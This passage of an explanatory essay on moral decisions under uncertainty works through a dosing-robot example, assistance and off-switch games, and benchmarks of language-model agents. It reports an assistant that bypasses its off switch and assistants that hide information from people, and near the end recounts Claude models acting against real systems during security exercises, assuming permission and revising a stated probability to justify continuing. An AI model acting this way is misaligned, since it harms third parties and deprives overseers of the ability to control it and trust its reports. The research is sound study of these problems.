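Someone still has to decide which checks a diligent agent would make. If the list includes a perfect check, however expensive, the robot could never give the medicine without it, because that check could turn any positive probability into certainty. The list should also include only checks available at the time. When the log is offline, the robot can't know what it would have shown, much as Linda couldn't know what she would have learned about the two handguns. In that case, the limit should apply to the robot's actual belief.

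Of these remedies, the limit on diligent beliefs addresses the problem most directly, and the penalty still helps discourage risks within the limit. A designer can sometimes avoid the problem by having the log sent to the robot automatically, so the robot doesn't choose whether to look.

### Why planners look too little

Even with a well-designed reward, a robot may look less often than it should if its planner saves time by first solving the problem as if the robot could see the state, as many planners do. Arora and colleagues call an action, such as reading the log, "informative" if it produces an observation but an agent that could see the state would never choose it. If the information adds more reward than the action gives up, a planner that never chooses the action loses at least the difference.

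One version of the tiger problem has a reward of 100 behind one door and nothing behind the other. Listening reveals which door has the reward but subtracts 1 from the score. An agent that opens a door at random scores 50 on average, while one that listens first scores 99. The dosing robot loses $7.92 - 1 = 6.92$ points if it never reads the log.

The bias is easiest to see in systems trained to imitate an expert who knows the state. The expert never needs to look, so the training data contain no examples of looking. A care robot trained on nurses who already knew which residents had taken their medicine would likewise have no examples of checking.

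Arora and colleagues make the same criticism of a method called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. In their tiger example, however, their formula for QMDP gives listening a score of $-1 + 100 = 99$ and opening a door a score of 50, so QMDP should listen. Its real fault is that it assumes every action that doesn't end the episode will reveal the state. If the dosing robot could also wait without penalty, QMDP would give waiting a score of 9 and reading the log a score of 8, so the robot would wait forever.

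The other example fits the criticism better. In it, a drone searches a small grid for a car. Climbing has a cost of 2 and reveals where the car is, while moving to a neighbouring square has a cost of 1. A planner that expects to know the car's position anyway has no reason to accept the higher cost of climbing.

Planners can also undervalue information that becomes useful only later. Suppose the dosing robot has read "taken", so its belief is 0.5, and further readings would be independent of the first. Withholding the medicine scores -1. One more reading followed by a decision scores -1.6 after the fee, so a planner that looks one step ahead will stop. But if the second reading is "not taken", the robot can take a third. That plan scores

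$$-1 + 0.5 \times (-0.2) + 0.5 \times 5.92 = 1.86$$

The second reading is worth its fee only because it may lead to the third.

*Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (Pokharel, 2024) describes how POMCP, a widely used planner that simulates many possible futures, can neglect actions that only gather information. POMCP runs more simulations of actions that have scored well so far. An action that only gathers information brings the agent no closer to its goal, so it may score poorly early on and rarely be simulated again. Pokharel added an entropy bonus to the rule that decides which action to simulate next. The new planner performed significantly better than POMCP on a test problem set in a hallway.

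Laouar and colleagues found that an entropy bonus can also make a planner perform worse. They compared four planners on tracking a moving target, collecting valuable rocks and tagging a moving opponent. A planner with a bonus based on the entropy of observations came last on all three problems, and on two of them it did worse than a planner that ignored future observations. Laouar and colleagues explain that such a bonus can favour observations unrelated to the reward. They didn't test Pokharel's planner, so the two results don't conflict directly.

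The first planner, VOIMCP, estimates the value of information itself. It has two versions of every action, one followed by an observation and one in which the plan ignores it. It favours the second version unless using the observation would improve the score by more than a chosen fraction $\kappa$. Skipping unhelpful observations leaves fewer possible futures to consider, so the planner can look further ahead with the same number of simulations.

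The choice of $\kappa$ is partly moral. Suppose the dosing robot used this criterion to decide whether to read a free log, with $\kappa = 0.1$ and a belief of 0.02. Giving the medicine at once scores 7.8 and reading first scores 8.42. The difference is less than 10%, so the robot would skip the log, and the probability of a double dose would be 0.02 instead of 0.002. Laouar and colleagues prove a bound on the total reward that such shortcuts can lose, but even a small loss of reward can come with a tenfold increase in the probability of a rare harm. They also warn that the planner may keep ignoring valuable information that is hard to recognise during the search. Designers can reduce $\kappa$ towards zero as the search continues, which removes the bias in the limit but takes more computing time.

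### When looking does harm

Looking or asking can also wrong someone. A blood test is intrusive, a camera records a resident's private life, and waiting for an answer can delay a medicine the resident needs. Andriotis and colleagues give observation its own cost in the reward, separate from repairs and damage. A care robot's designer can do the same with

$$r(b,\text{check}) = -f - m - d\,(1-p)$$

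where $f$ is the practical cost, $m$ is the moral cost of the intrusion and $d$ is the harm of delaying a needed dose. The delay matters only if the resident has not had the dose, which has probability $1-p$. If $d$ is 3 and the belief is 0.1, the delay adds an expected cost of 2.7. The log would still be worth reading, since a reading is worth 7.92. At a belief of 0.02, a reading is worth only 0.62, so the delay alone would make it a mistake.

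Residents can help set $m$ by comparing the intrusion with a harm that already has a score. Missing a needed dose loses 12 points, the difference between 10 and -2. If a resident would accept one missed dose to avoid four blood tests, $m$ is 3 for each test.

Suppose the blood test is 99% accurate, has no cost besides its moral cost, and makes errors independently of the log. It is worth 9.79 compared with giving the medicine at once, far more than its moral cost. But testing everyone scores 8.79 before the moral cost and 5.79 after it, slightly less than the 5.92 that reading the log scores after its fee. The best of these plans is to read the log first and test only after a "taken" reading, when the test is worth 5.44. This plan scores 6.36 and spares 82% of residents the test. An intrusive check should therefore have to improve on the least intrusive check available, not just on acting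 without checking.

The same comparison applies to continuous monitoring. Andriotis and colleagues distinguish the value of occasional inspections from the extra value of a permanent monitoring system. With a free camera that always showed whether the resident had taken the medicine, the robot would score 9 points a day, compared with 5.92 with the log. The camera is therefore worth at most 3.08 points a day, and many residents might reasonably value not being filmed more than that.

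Some effects of asking should be modelled as state transitions rather than as a penalty for asking. A resident who is asked the same question five times may become distressed and refuse a medicine they would otherwise have accepted. The model can represent this as a change in what the resident wants, which then affects every later action.

Subtracting a penalty for an intrusion may also misrepresent what is wrong with it. Lee-Stronach imagines that the manager can find out who is less productive only by violating both employees' privacy. The simplest model subtracts a penalty for the violation from the 0.49 that the investigation was worth. But he suggests that the value of choosing on merit may depend on having respected the employees' privacy. If so, the violation also removes some or all of the 0.49. A designer can model this by recording in the state how the agent obtained its information,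 so that the reward for a later action depends on it.

If residents completely reject a form of looking, such as a secret search of their rooms, the designer should remove it from the robot's available actions. The robot always knows whether it is carrying out a search, so it can obey this ban with certainty. The designer must also remove the search from the list of checks that a diligent agent would make. Otherwise the harm limit could forbid the robot to give the medicine until it has done a search that the ban prohibits.

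## Acting with people who see different things

So far the dosing robot has decided alone, and residents have only supplied it with evidence. Often the robot and the resident each know something the other doesn't. For example, the robot has read the log, while a resident who can't remember taking a pill still knows whether they want one today. Suppose 80% of residents want the medicine, and the rewards for them are the same as before. For the other 20%, giving it scores -20, or -100 if it is a double dose, and withholding it scores 0. Neither reading the log nor asking the resident lowers the score.

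| Who decides | What they know | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| The resident alone | Whether they want the medicine | -0.80 |
| The robot alone | What the log shows | 2.10 |
| Both together | Both | 5.54 |

The robot can reach 5.54 by withholding the medicine after a "taken" reading and asking the resident after "not taken". It can also reach this score by asking every time, provided it tells the resident what the log shows. If it asks every time without mentioning the log, it scores -0.80, because residents who want the medicine will accept it even when the log reads "taken".

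### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model of this kind of cooperation, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on the state $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a fixed parameter $\theta$ that represents what the person cares about. Only the person knows $\theta$, but both can see the state and each other's actions.

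Because the person and the robot share a reward, the person has a reason to teach the robot, which has a reason to learn. In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.51 and the robot starts out considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the person ignores the robot and makes two paperclips, worth 1.02, the robot infers only that $\theta$ is above 0.5 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that concludes the person values the two almost equally will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. A robot that assumes people always act as if nobody were watching would misread the person's choice to make one of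 each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game can be turned into a POMDP. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see. At each step, the coordinator chooses the robot's action and a rule giving the person's action for each possible $\theta$. The hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and the robot needs to remember only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

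The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of possible values of $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the coordinator's number of actions as $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}|A^R|$, where $\Theta$ is the set of those values. If the person and the robot each have three actions and $\theta$ has ten possible values, the coordinator has 177,147 actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this planning as still too slow for a robot to do while working. It offers an exact solution for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, which might include asking a resident one clear question. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead has both sides learn over many rounds. Its guarantee is measured against about 63% of the benchmark score, and learning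 is faster if the two sides first agree on a code that links the person's actions to the assistant's policies.

### When a helpful assistant hides information

The original game assumes that both sides see the state, so it doesn't cover the resident who can't see the log. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption and ask whether an assistant that fully shares the person's goals would ever obstruct what the person sees. They call an action "observation-interfering" if another action would have the same effects and immediate reward but give the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could reproduce the second, but not the reverse.

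An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere. In one example, the assistant tries to install software, with a 50% chance of success, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. Running the experiment scores 1 if the installation worked and -2 if it failed. Without a log, running it scores -0.5 on average, so the person does nothing and scores 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the person runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and the average score rises to 0.5.

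An assistant with private information can do best by interfering, even when the person is choosing optimally. In another example, a person asks for a list of the available versions of a program, but only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the person's other software. The assistant can remove versions from the list but can't send a message. If three versions are available and one is compatible, a person who sees the full list has a one-in-three chance of choosing correctly. If the assistant removes the other two, the person is certain to choose correctly.

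This seems to conflict with the result that information never has negative value for a single agent. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy. A list shortened at random gives the person less information than the full one. But if the person knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, they can tell from the short list which versions are compatible, and nobody could work that out from the full list. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy doesn't interfere in this broader sense. If a more informative policy with the same effects existed, the assistant could switch to it, and the person could ignore the extra information and do just as well.

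The assistant may also interfere with what the person sees to find out what they want. Suppose someone must choose between two computers, both built around ordinary processors (CPUs). The assistant will later choose for them between a CPU machine and one built around graphics chips (GPUs), without knowing which they prefer. It can make one of the two CPU machines look like a GPU machine and watch what the person picks. The person's choice is worth 1 if it is right, and the assistant's later choice is worth 10 if it is right. If every preference is equally likely, an honest display scores $1 + 5 = 6$ on average and the false one scores $0.5 + 10 = 10.5$.

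A person who played optimally would remove this incentive by using the present choice as a signal, for example by picking the first machine to mean "I prefer GPUs". Emmons and colleagues find that implausible, since it requires a prearranged code and may mean choosing the worse machine. Letting the person state the preference removes the incentive more naturally. If the person and the assistant can both send messages, there is an optimal solution in which the assistant never interferes and the person can take everything at face value. An agent that can ask therefore has little justification for staging a false choice. But the proof assumes that communicating takes no time or effort and that both sides understand the messages. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant in practice because neither assumption always holds.

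### Hiding information from people who make mistakes

Even an assistant with no private information may do better by telling a fallible person less. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U(a)}$, where $U(a)$ is the action's expected utility and a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.

In their example, a person must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page says which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. With $\beta = 1$, the scores are:

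- Full page: $\frac12 \times 7 \times \frac{e^7}{e^7+1} + \frac12 \times 1 \times \frac{e}{e+1} \approx 3.86$
- Summary: $4 \times \frac{e^4}{e^4+1} \approx 3.93$

The assistant should therefore show the summary. The full page scores lower because people in this model become careless when they learn that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues suggest that the full page is more complicated and so easier to misread, but the formula has no term for the page's length. If people chose wrongly 5% of the time whatever the stakes, both pages would score 3.8. Even within the Boltzmann model, the full page is better when $\beta$ is small enough. A designer would need good evidence about how people make mistakes before letting an agent withhold facts for their benefit.

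Their experiment simulates a similar trade-off. A person chooses one of five products, each worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. The person sees one number for each product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them. The assistant can hide products but can't say why. Across 30,000 simulated games per setting, hiding products always lowered the score when the assistant had no private numbers, and the more it had, the more it gained from hiding.

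The extreme cases have exact solutions when the assistant sees two private numbers. If the person picks at random, showing everything scores 1 on average and hiding four products scores 1.21, because the assistant then makes the choice. If the person always picks the best number they can see, showing everything scores 1.33, hiding one product scores 1.35 and hiding four scores 1.21. Hiding products therefore gains very little with a competent person, and hiding too many lowers the score. The experiment involved no real people, who might also object to having options removed.

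### When an assistant should wait for permission

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2017, is an assistance game about shutdown. An assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, the assistant loses nothing by waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when each side has private information.

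In the paper's main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

| Operating system | Score for running legacy code | Score for running modern code |
|---|---|---|
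| 1.0 | 3 | -5 |
| 2.0 | -1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code scores -1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it scores 2. The overall average is 1. The assistant can raise this to $(3 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$, the best possible average without messages, by running legacy code immediately and waiting only when the code is modern. An assistant that maximises the person's own reward therefore sometimes bypasses the off switch.

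Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by always waiting if its observations add nothing to the person's, and that it never needs to wait if the person's observations add nothing to its own. Giving the person more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best average score is 1, reached when the assistant always waits. If the person sees the full number, always waiting scores about 1.17, but running one type of code immediately and waiting with the other scores 1.33. The extra information allows a better division of labour, which in this case involves less waiting. Giving the assistant less information can also make it wait less.

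Messages can solve the problem if they carry enough information. If the assistant in the main example names the type of code and then waits, the person can run the code only when it is compatible, for an average of $(3 + 5)/4 = 2$. This beats 1.75 and leaves every decision with the person. But allowing too few messages can be worse than allowing none. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant has three possible observations. The assistant always waits when it can't send any information, almost never waits when it has two messages, and can again always wait when it has three. Designers should therefore be wary of restricting a care robot to a few stock phrases.

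These results assume that waiting doesn't reduce the reward, that the person is rational and that the reward captures everything the person cares about. If the reward leaves something out, a policy that scores 1.75 by acting alone may be worse for the person than one that scores 1. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, therefore ranks waiting for the person first and the task last, with keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding lasting side effects in between. In the one-step game, an agent with this ranking waits regardless of what it or the person knows, so the odd effects of information disappear.

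Nayebi also proves that such deference doesn't by itself guarantee that the person benefits. The dosing robot that always asks but never mentions the log is perfectly deferential and scores -0.80. It also meets Nayebi's condition for truthfulness, which requires the agent's statements to be true but doesn't require it to make any. Only the lowest-ranked goal, the task, gives it a reason to mention the log. Nayebi proves that the person benefits on average if they always stop harmful actions and stopping has an average value of at least zero. Withholding the medicine averages -1.44 here, so the guarantee doesn't cover this robot.

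### Making a question work as a warning

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and lets the agent act or ask at each one. Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds private information on both sides. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval of an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. Retrieving the item is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and -840 if it isn't.

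The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so the retrieval seems worth $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$. An operator who sticks to that estimate will approve the retrieval even if the robot asks. Asking carries a penalty of 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the question raises the operator's probability of a hazard to 1, and the operator stops the retrieval. The robot thinks there is only a 50% chance that the operator is someone who would want to stop it, but asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above $100/840$, or about 12%.

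This is a problem for an agent that always waits. If the robot asks before every retrieval, its question doesn't warn the operator of anything, and the operator goes back to an estimate of 49. Such an agent needs to say what it has found. Tong also shows that an operator can learn over repeated rounds, either from accidents or from the robot's earlier questions. Learning from accidents is unsafe when an accident means a double dose.

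### Several people, or one who cannot answer

Everything so far assumes one person whose goals the agent shares. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that, under this assumption, the person always does best by sending an honest message. With several people, someone may do better by lying. Suppose two residents share a room, and a robot opens or closes the window to maximise the sum of their stated preferences. If one would gain 3 from having it open and the other 5 from having it closed, the first can get it opened by claiming a gain of 6. The designers of Baum and colleagues' hospital robot similarly worried that patients who could state their own priority might exaggerate it.

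Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study an assistant that serves several people with different preferences. Gibbard's theorem implies that any deterministic way of choosing among three or more outcomes either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards people for acting strategically. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) find that the assistant can avoid this problem by first watching people work for themselves, because misleading it then means doing work they value less. If people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions, their work reflects their true preferences. Care-home residents who depend on others for most things are unlikely to meet that condition.

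When people's interests are directly opposed, even honest advice can fail. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, consider an AI that can't tell a defender from an attacker, so both receive its advice. In one game, two players each search one of two places for a treasure and split it if they both find it. Without advice, each expects half the treasure. If only the defender knew where it was, the defender would expect three quarters, but if the AI tells both, each again expects half. Mattsson and colleagues use games of pure conflict because help and harm are easy to define there, not because most real interactions are like that. Still, a robot that reads out the medicine log to anyone who asks could help a thief as well as a nurse.

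The shared reward also leaves out anyone who isn't a player. If a driverless car plays an assistance game with its passenger, a child behind a parked SUV counts only as much as the passenger cares about the child. The designer has to protect the child separately, for instance with a harm limit.

Finally, the affected person may be unable to answer. Suppose the medicine is logged as "not taken" and a resident with advanced dementia can't say whether they want it. The robot knows only that 80% of residents do. Giving the medicine then scores 2.73 and withholding it -1.58, so the robot gives it, even to the 20% who don't want it. It could ask a relative, whose answer is evidence about the resident's wishes but may also reflect the relative's own. On these figures, a relative's "no" should stop the robot only if the relative judges such wishes correctly more than about 67% of the time. The resident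 may also turn away or clamp their jaw, as Backhouse and colleagues describe. An assistance game can treat this as the resident's action, but its fixed $\theta$ can't represent a resident who was willing until the robot moved too fast.

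## Testing language-model agents on incomplete cases

The dosing robot's designer can look up the probability the robot assigns to a resident having had today's dose, or to a silent resident wanting it. Agents built on large language models usually have no such number. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as the model and a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. Unless the agent's builders add an explicit belief tracker, an inspector can examine only the text in the prompt and the model's own comments.

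Testers therefore have to work from behaviour. They change something in a case and watch whether the agent acts differently.

### Three abilities and a test for each

Suppose a language model now runs the dosing robot. It reads a resident's care record, can open the dispenser's log or message a nurse, and then gives or withholds the medicine. To act well on an incomplete record, it needs to identify the moral facts in the record, detect when one is missing, and request it.

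| Ability | First version of the case | Second version | Sign of the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a moral fact | A line among the routine notes records that the resident took the pill at breakfast | The line records that the resident did not take it | The agent withholds the medicine in the first version and gives it in the second |
| Seeing that a fact is missing | The record covers today's dose | The line about today's dose is gone | The agent treats the dose as unknown only in the second version |
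| Asking | The line is gone, and the instructions tell the agent to read the log | The line is gone, and the log is available but the instructions don't mention it | The agent reads the log before acting in both versions |

The test of asking compares how an agent behaves with and without instructions to read the log, following a proposal in *Before Agents Decide* by Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026). An agent that reads the log only when instructed can use the tool but doesn't recognise when it needs to.

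Liu and colleagues also want testers to measure whether an agent uses what it finds. With the dosing robot's original numbers, an agent that reads the log and acts on it scores 5.92. An agent that reads the log but gives the medicine regardless scores -2, one point less than if it had not read the log.

Sometimes the agent can fill a gap without asking anyone. The record might show how many pills the pharmacy delivered on Monday and, on another page, how many are left. Liu and colleagues count rearranging such evidence as a way of preparing for a decision. They also count probing, which creates new evidence. For example, the robot could offer a resident a glass of water to see whether they are willing to swallow anything. A tester should give credit for any of these steps that the agent takes before acting.

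### Moral cases with and without clutter

Few tests of moral judgement have measured whether a model detects that it lacks information. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) name one exception, *ClarifyDelphi* (2023). In that paper, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a system to ask clarifying questions about moral situations, rewarding it for questions whose answers could change the judgement. Kilov and colleagues then ran two experiments.

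The first study used 12 short cases, three from each of four published sources. Six language models and 22 members of the public answered the same five questions about a case: which features matter morally, how much each one matters, why they matter, what to conclude overall, and what further information would be relevant. A separate group of 590 people compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each question.

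Those published cases made the models' task easier by leaving out distracting details and using words such as "steal" that indicate what is at stake. For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues prepared 12 unpublished cases, removed the morally loaded words and mixed the relevant details with irrelevant ones. They also included answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people compared the results.

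| Question | Models compared with the public, published cases | Models compared with the public, new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying morally important features | 4 better, none worse | None better, 3 worse |
| Weighing the features | 3 better, none worse | None better, 2 worse |
| Giving reasons | 1 better, none worse | No clear difference |
| Reaching a conclusion | 1 better, none worse | No clear difference |
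| Naming further information | 4 better, none worse | 1 better, none worse |

The differences were modest. DeepSeek V3 had the largest lead on further information in the published cases, equivalent to winning about 55% of comparisons with a human answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the public at identifying important features in the first experiment, but its expected share of wins fell to about 41% in the second. The philosophers did no better than the public on any question.

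In the second experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse than the public at identifying the facts it was given, but it was the only model that did better than the public at naming missing facts. This is a good reason to test the two abilities separately.

The cause of the reversal is less clear. Kilov and colleagues changed the cases, the wording and the amount of clutter at once, and they didn't run the same case with and without clutter. The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several for each case but took the first answer from each model. The question about further information prompted every model to look for gaps, so a model can answer it well and still never ask for missing information when acting as an agent.

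All six models date from early 2025 or before. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight newer ones and did compare the same cases with and without clutter. The models listed the morally relevant features of 1,000 generated cases, then did so again with an emotional story or an unrelated chat history before the case, or irrelevant details mixed into it. A fixed program scored how similar the two lists were. Lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61 on average, while the models' lists with and without clutter averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Clutter often changed the number of features a model listed, but by this measure it had little effect on what those features were about.

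The score is an average over the whole list, so it could hide a single important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features, each matching its counterpart at 0.86. If clutter then makes the model overlook the line about the morning dose, and the best match for that feature falls to 0.61, the average falls only to 0.835. But a dosing agent that overlooked that line could give a double dose. The researchers acknowledge that a model would get a perfect score if it produced the same vague list for every version of a case.

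Stable lists don't guarantee stable decisions either. The emotional stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026). Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, cite its finding that such distractors can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) covers details that do matter morally, such as how closely the people involved are related. These details changed the judgements of nearly all 22 models, but a model that agreed with people about the basic cases didn't necessarily change its judgements in the way people did.

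### When testers supply the missing fact

Listing moral features is still some way from acting on them. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested what nine models did in three simulated jobs:

- A monitoring agent detects a leak at a chemical plant but has orders to wait for legal review.
- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who earlier declined one because of the price.
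- An agent at a financial company gets a direct question about data policies, but its instructions favour linking to the online policy.

In each run, the agent either takes a particular action or does not, and both choices are defensible given the information in the original case. Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each case at five levels of stakes and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. They then added information that settled the case for or against the action, and ran each combination 20 times in each direction. This came to 3,500 trials per job and 10,500 per model.

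Paraphrasing a case without changing the stakes or any relevant facts could reverse what a model did. The largest change was 99 percentage points, in how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action. For eight of the nine models, the rate varied by more than 50 points across wordings of at least one case.

These spreads come from dilemmas, where a small change can alter the decision. The dosing robot's best action also changes at a belief of 0.107, and near that point the other action is almost as good. A large spread is therefore less alarming in a close case than in a clear one, but it still means a care home couldn't predict an agent's behaviour from a test with a single wording.

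The settled cases reveal more because added information gives them a right answer. At the chemical plant, that information might be a manager's permission to intervene. At the financial company, it might be that the internal documents contain errors, so only the link leads to correct information. GPT-5.4 chose correctly in every settled financial case, although its choices had been erratic when the case was open.

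Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse, disclosing the details almost every time in the open case but choosing correctly in only about 72% of the settled ones. In some runs it still disclosed them after the legal team had reported the errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. If it chose correctly in every settled trial where disclosure was right, it withheld the details in only 43% of those where disclosure was wrong. Mistral Large, GLM 5.1 and Llama 3.3 wavered in the open financial case and often continued to waver after new information had settled it.

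Filling a gap in the record may therefore not be enough. A dosing agent with a strong habit of giving medicine on schedule might still give a dose that is already logged as "taken".

A model's good result in one job also predicted little about its result in another. On an overall scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 at the chemical plant and 0.21 at the financial company. Libert and colleagues conclude that no model they tested has a policy coherent enough for alignment to apply to it. Three scripted dilemmas are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but they do show that a care home should test an agent on the job it will do.

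### Whether agents ask about what matters

In Libert and colleagues' tests, waiting for a person counts as declining to act and ends the run, so an agent can't ask a question and use the answer. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that lets agents do this. Its 43 tasks are planning problems, such as routing vehicles or rostering nurses. They involve no moral judgement, but they resemble the dosing robot's problem. The agent gets a request and incomplete records, and a simulated operator who knows the missing facts answers questions about particular objects.

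A solver works out which missing facts could change the best plan. Tang and colleagues also include "twins", facts that sound just as important but make no difference to it. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't. For the dosing robot, a twin would be whether the resident next door has had a dose. An agent that asks indiscriminately will learn relevant facts and twins about equally often.

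| Model | First plans that could not work, with facts missing | Relevant facts learned before the first plan | Twins learned before the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the agents had every fact from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were unworkable. They could therefore solve most of the problems once they knew about them, but they didn't uncover them on their own. Asking more questions didn't fix this. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

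If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. This helped even GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked fewer than one question per task on average, because a rejection is a sign that something is wrong. Tang and colleagues therefore judge an agent's questions by its first plan, before any rejection. A moral test should also use the first plan, since some actions, such as giving a double dose, can't be undone.

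The result also depends on who responds to the agent. In 79 sessions with human operators, 43% of the operators' replies to a wrong plan left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user. Tang and colleagues therefore adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like the people. A tester who has a language model play the nurse should do the same, or the agent may get more help than busy staff would give it.

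The methods apply to moral cases better than the percentages do. Ask2Decide's operator refuses to answer broad questions such as "Is there anything else I should know?", but a nurse might answer one with exactly the fact needed. In moral cases, people would also have to agree on something like the dosing robot's rewards before the solver could establish that the dose matters and the neighbour's dose doesn't.

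### Real or simulated as the hidden fact

For an agent in a test, the most important moral fact may be whether its surroundings are real, because breaking into a company's computer system can do harm that breaking into a mock one would not. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

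Anthropic initially wrote in July that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By September, its researchers thought that account had relied too much on what the models said they believed. They found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated and clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. The researchers then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems, so the model was able to recognize real evidence even though it rarely did so during the task.

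The researchers also reran the model from certain decision points with edited evidence. At one of these, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. An unambiguous notice that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from continuing by the original route, though in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated alternative.

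When the researchers asked for the probability that the target was real, the model answered 5%. If harming a real company is 100 times as bad as failing the exercise, the agent should proceed under the dosing robot's rule only when that probability is below $1/101$, or about 1%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding at 5%, the model lowered its estimate to between 1% and 2%, or less, and continued. A tester can't treat such an answer as a POMDP belief, because the model changed its estimate to fit its action.

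Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it had permission. It acted against the company in roughly two-thirds of reruns, with or without further evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was forbidden reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit message from the operator reduced it to zero. A test that varied only whether the target was real would not have shown that the model acted because it assumed permission.

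Whether an agent stops can also depend on when it gets a fact and what it is allowed to do. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when it was reminded which systems were in bounds just before the decision, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Another model had attacked outside systems after its original target shut down. When given a way to end the task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding the target gone.

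In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both later models. The later models took such actions only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was fake, so these figures don't measure how often they would harm a real system.

### Apparent wrongdoing in partial records

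An agent can also do harm by treating an incomplete record as complete. Suppose the dosing agent finds that a nurse has signed out twice the usual amount of a strong painkiller. The nurse may be stealing it, or a doctor may have changed the prescription by phone. Reporting a theft to the police may ruin an innocent person's career, but doing nothing may leave a resident in pain.

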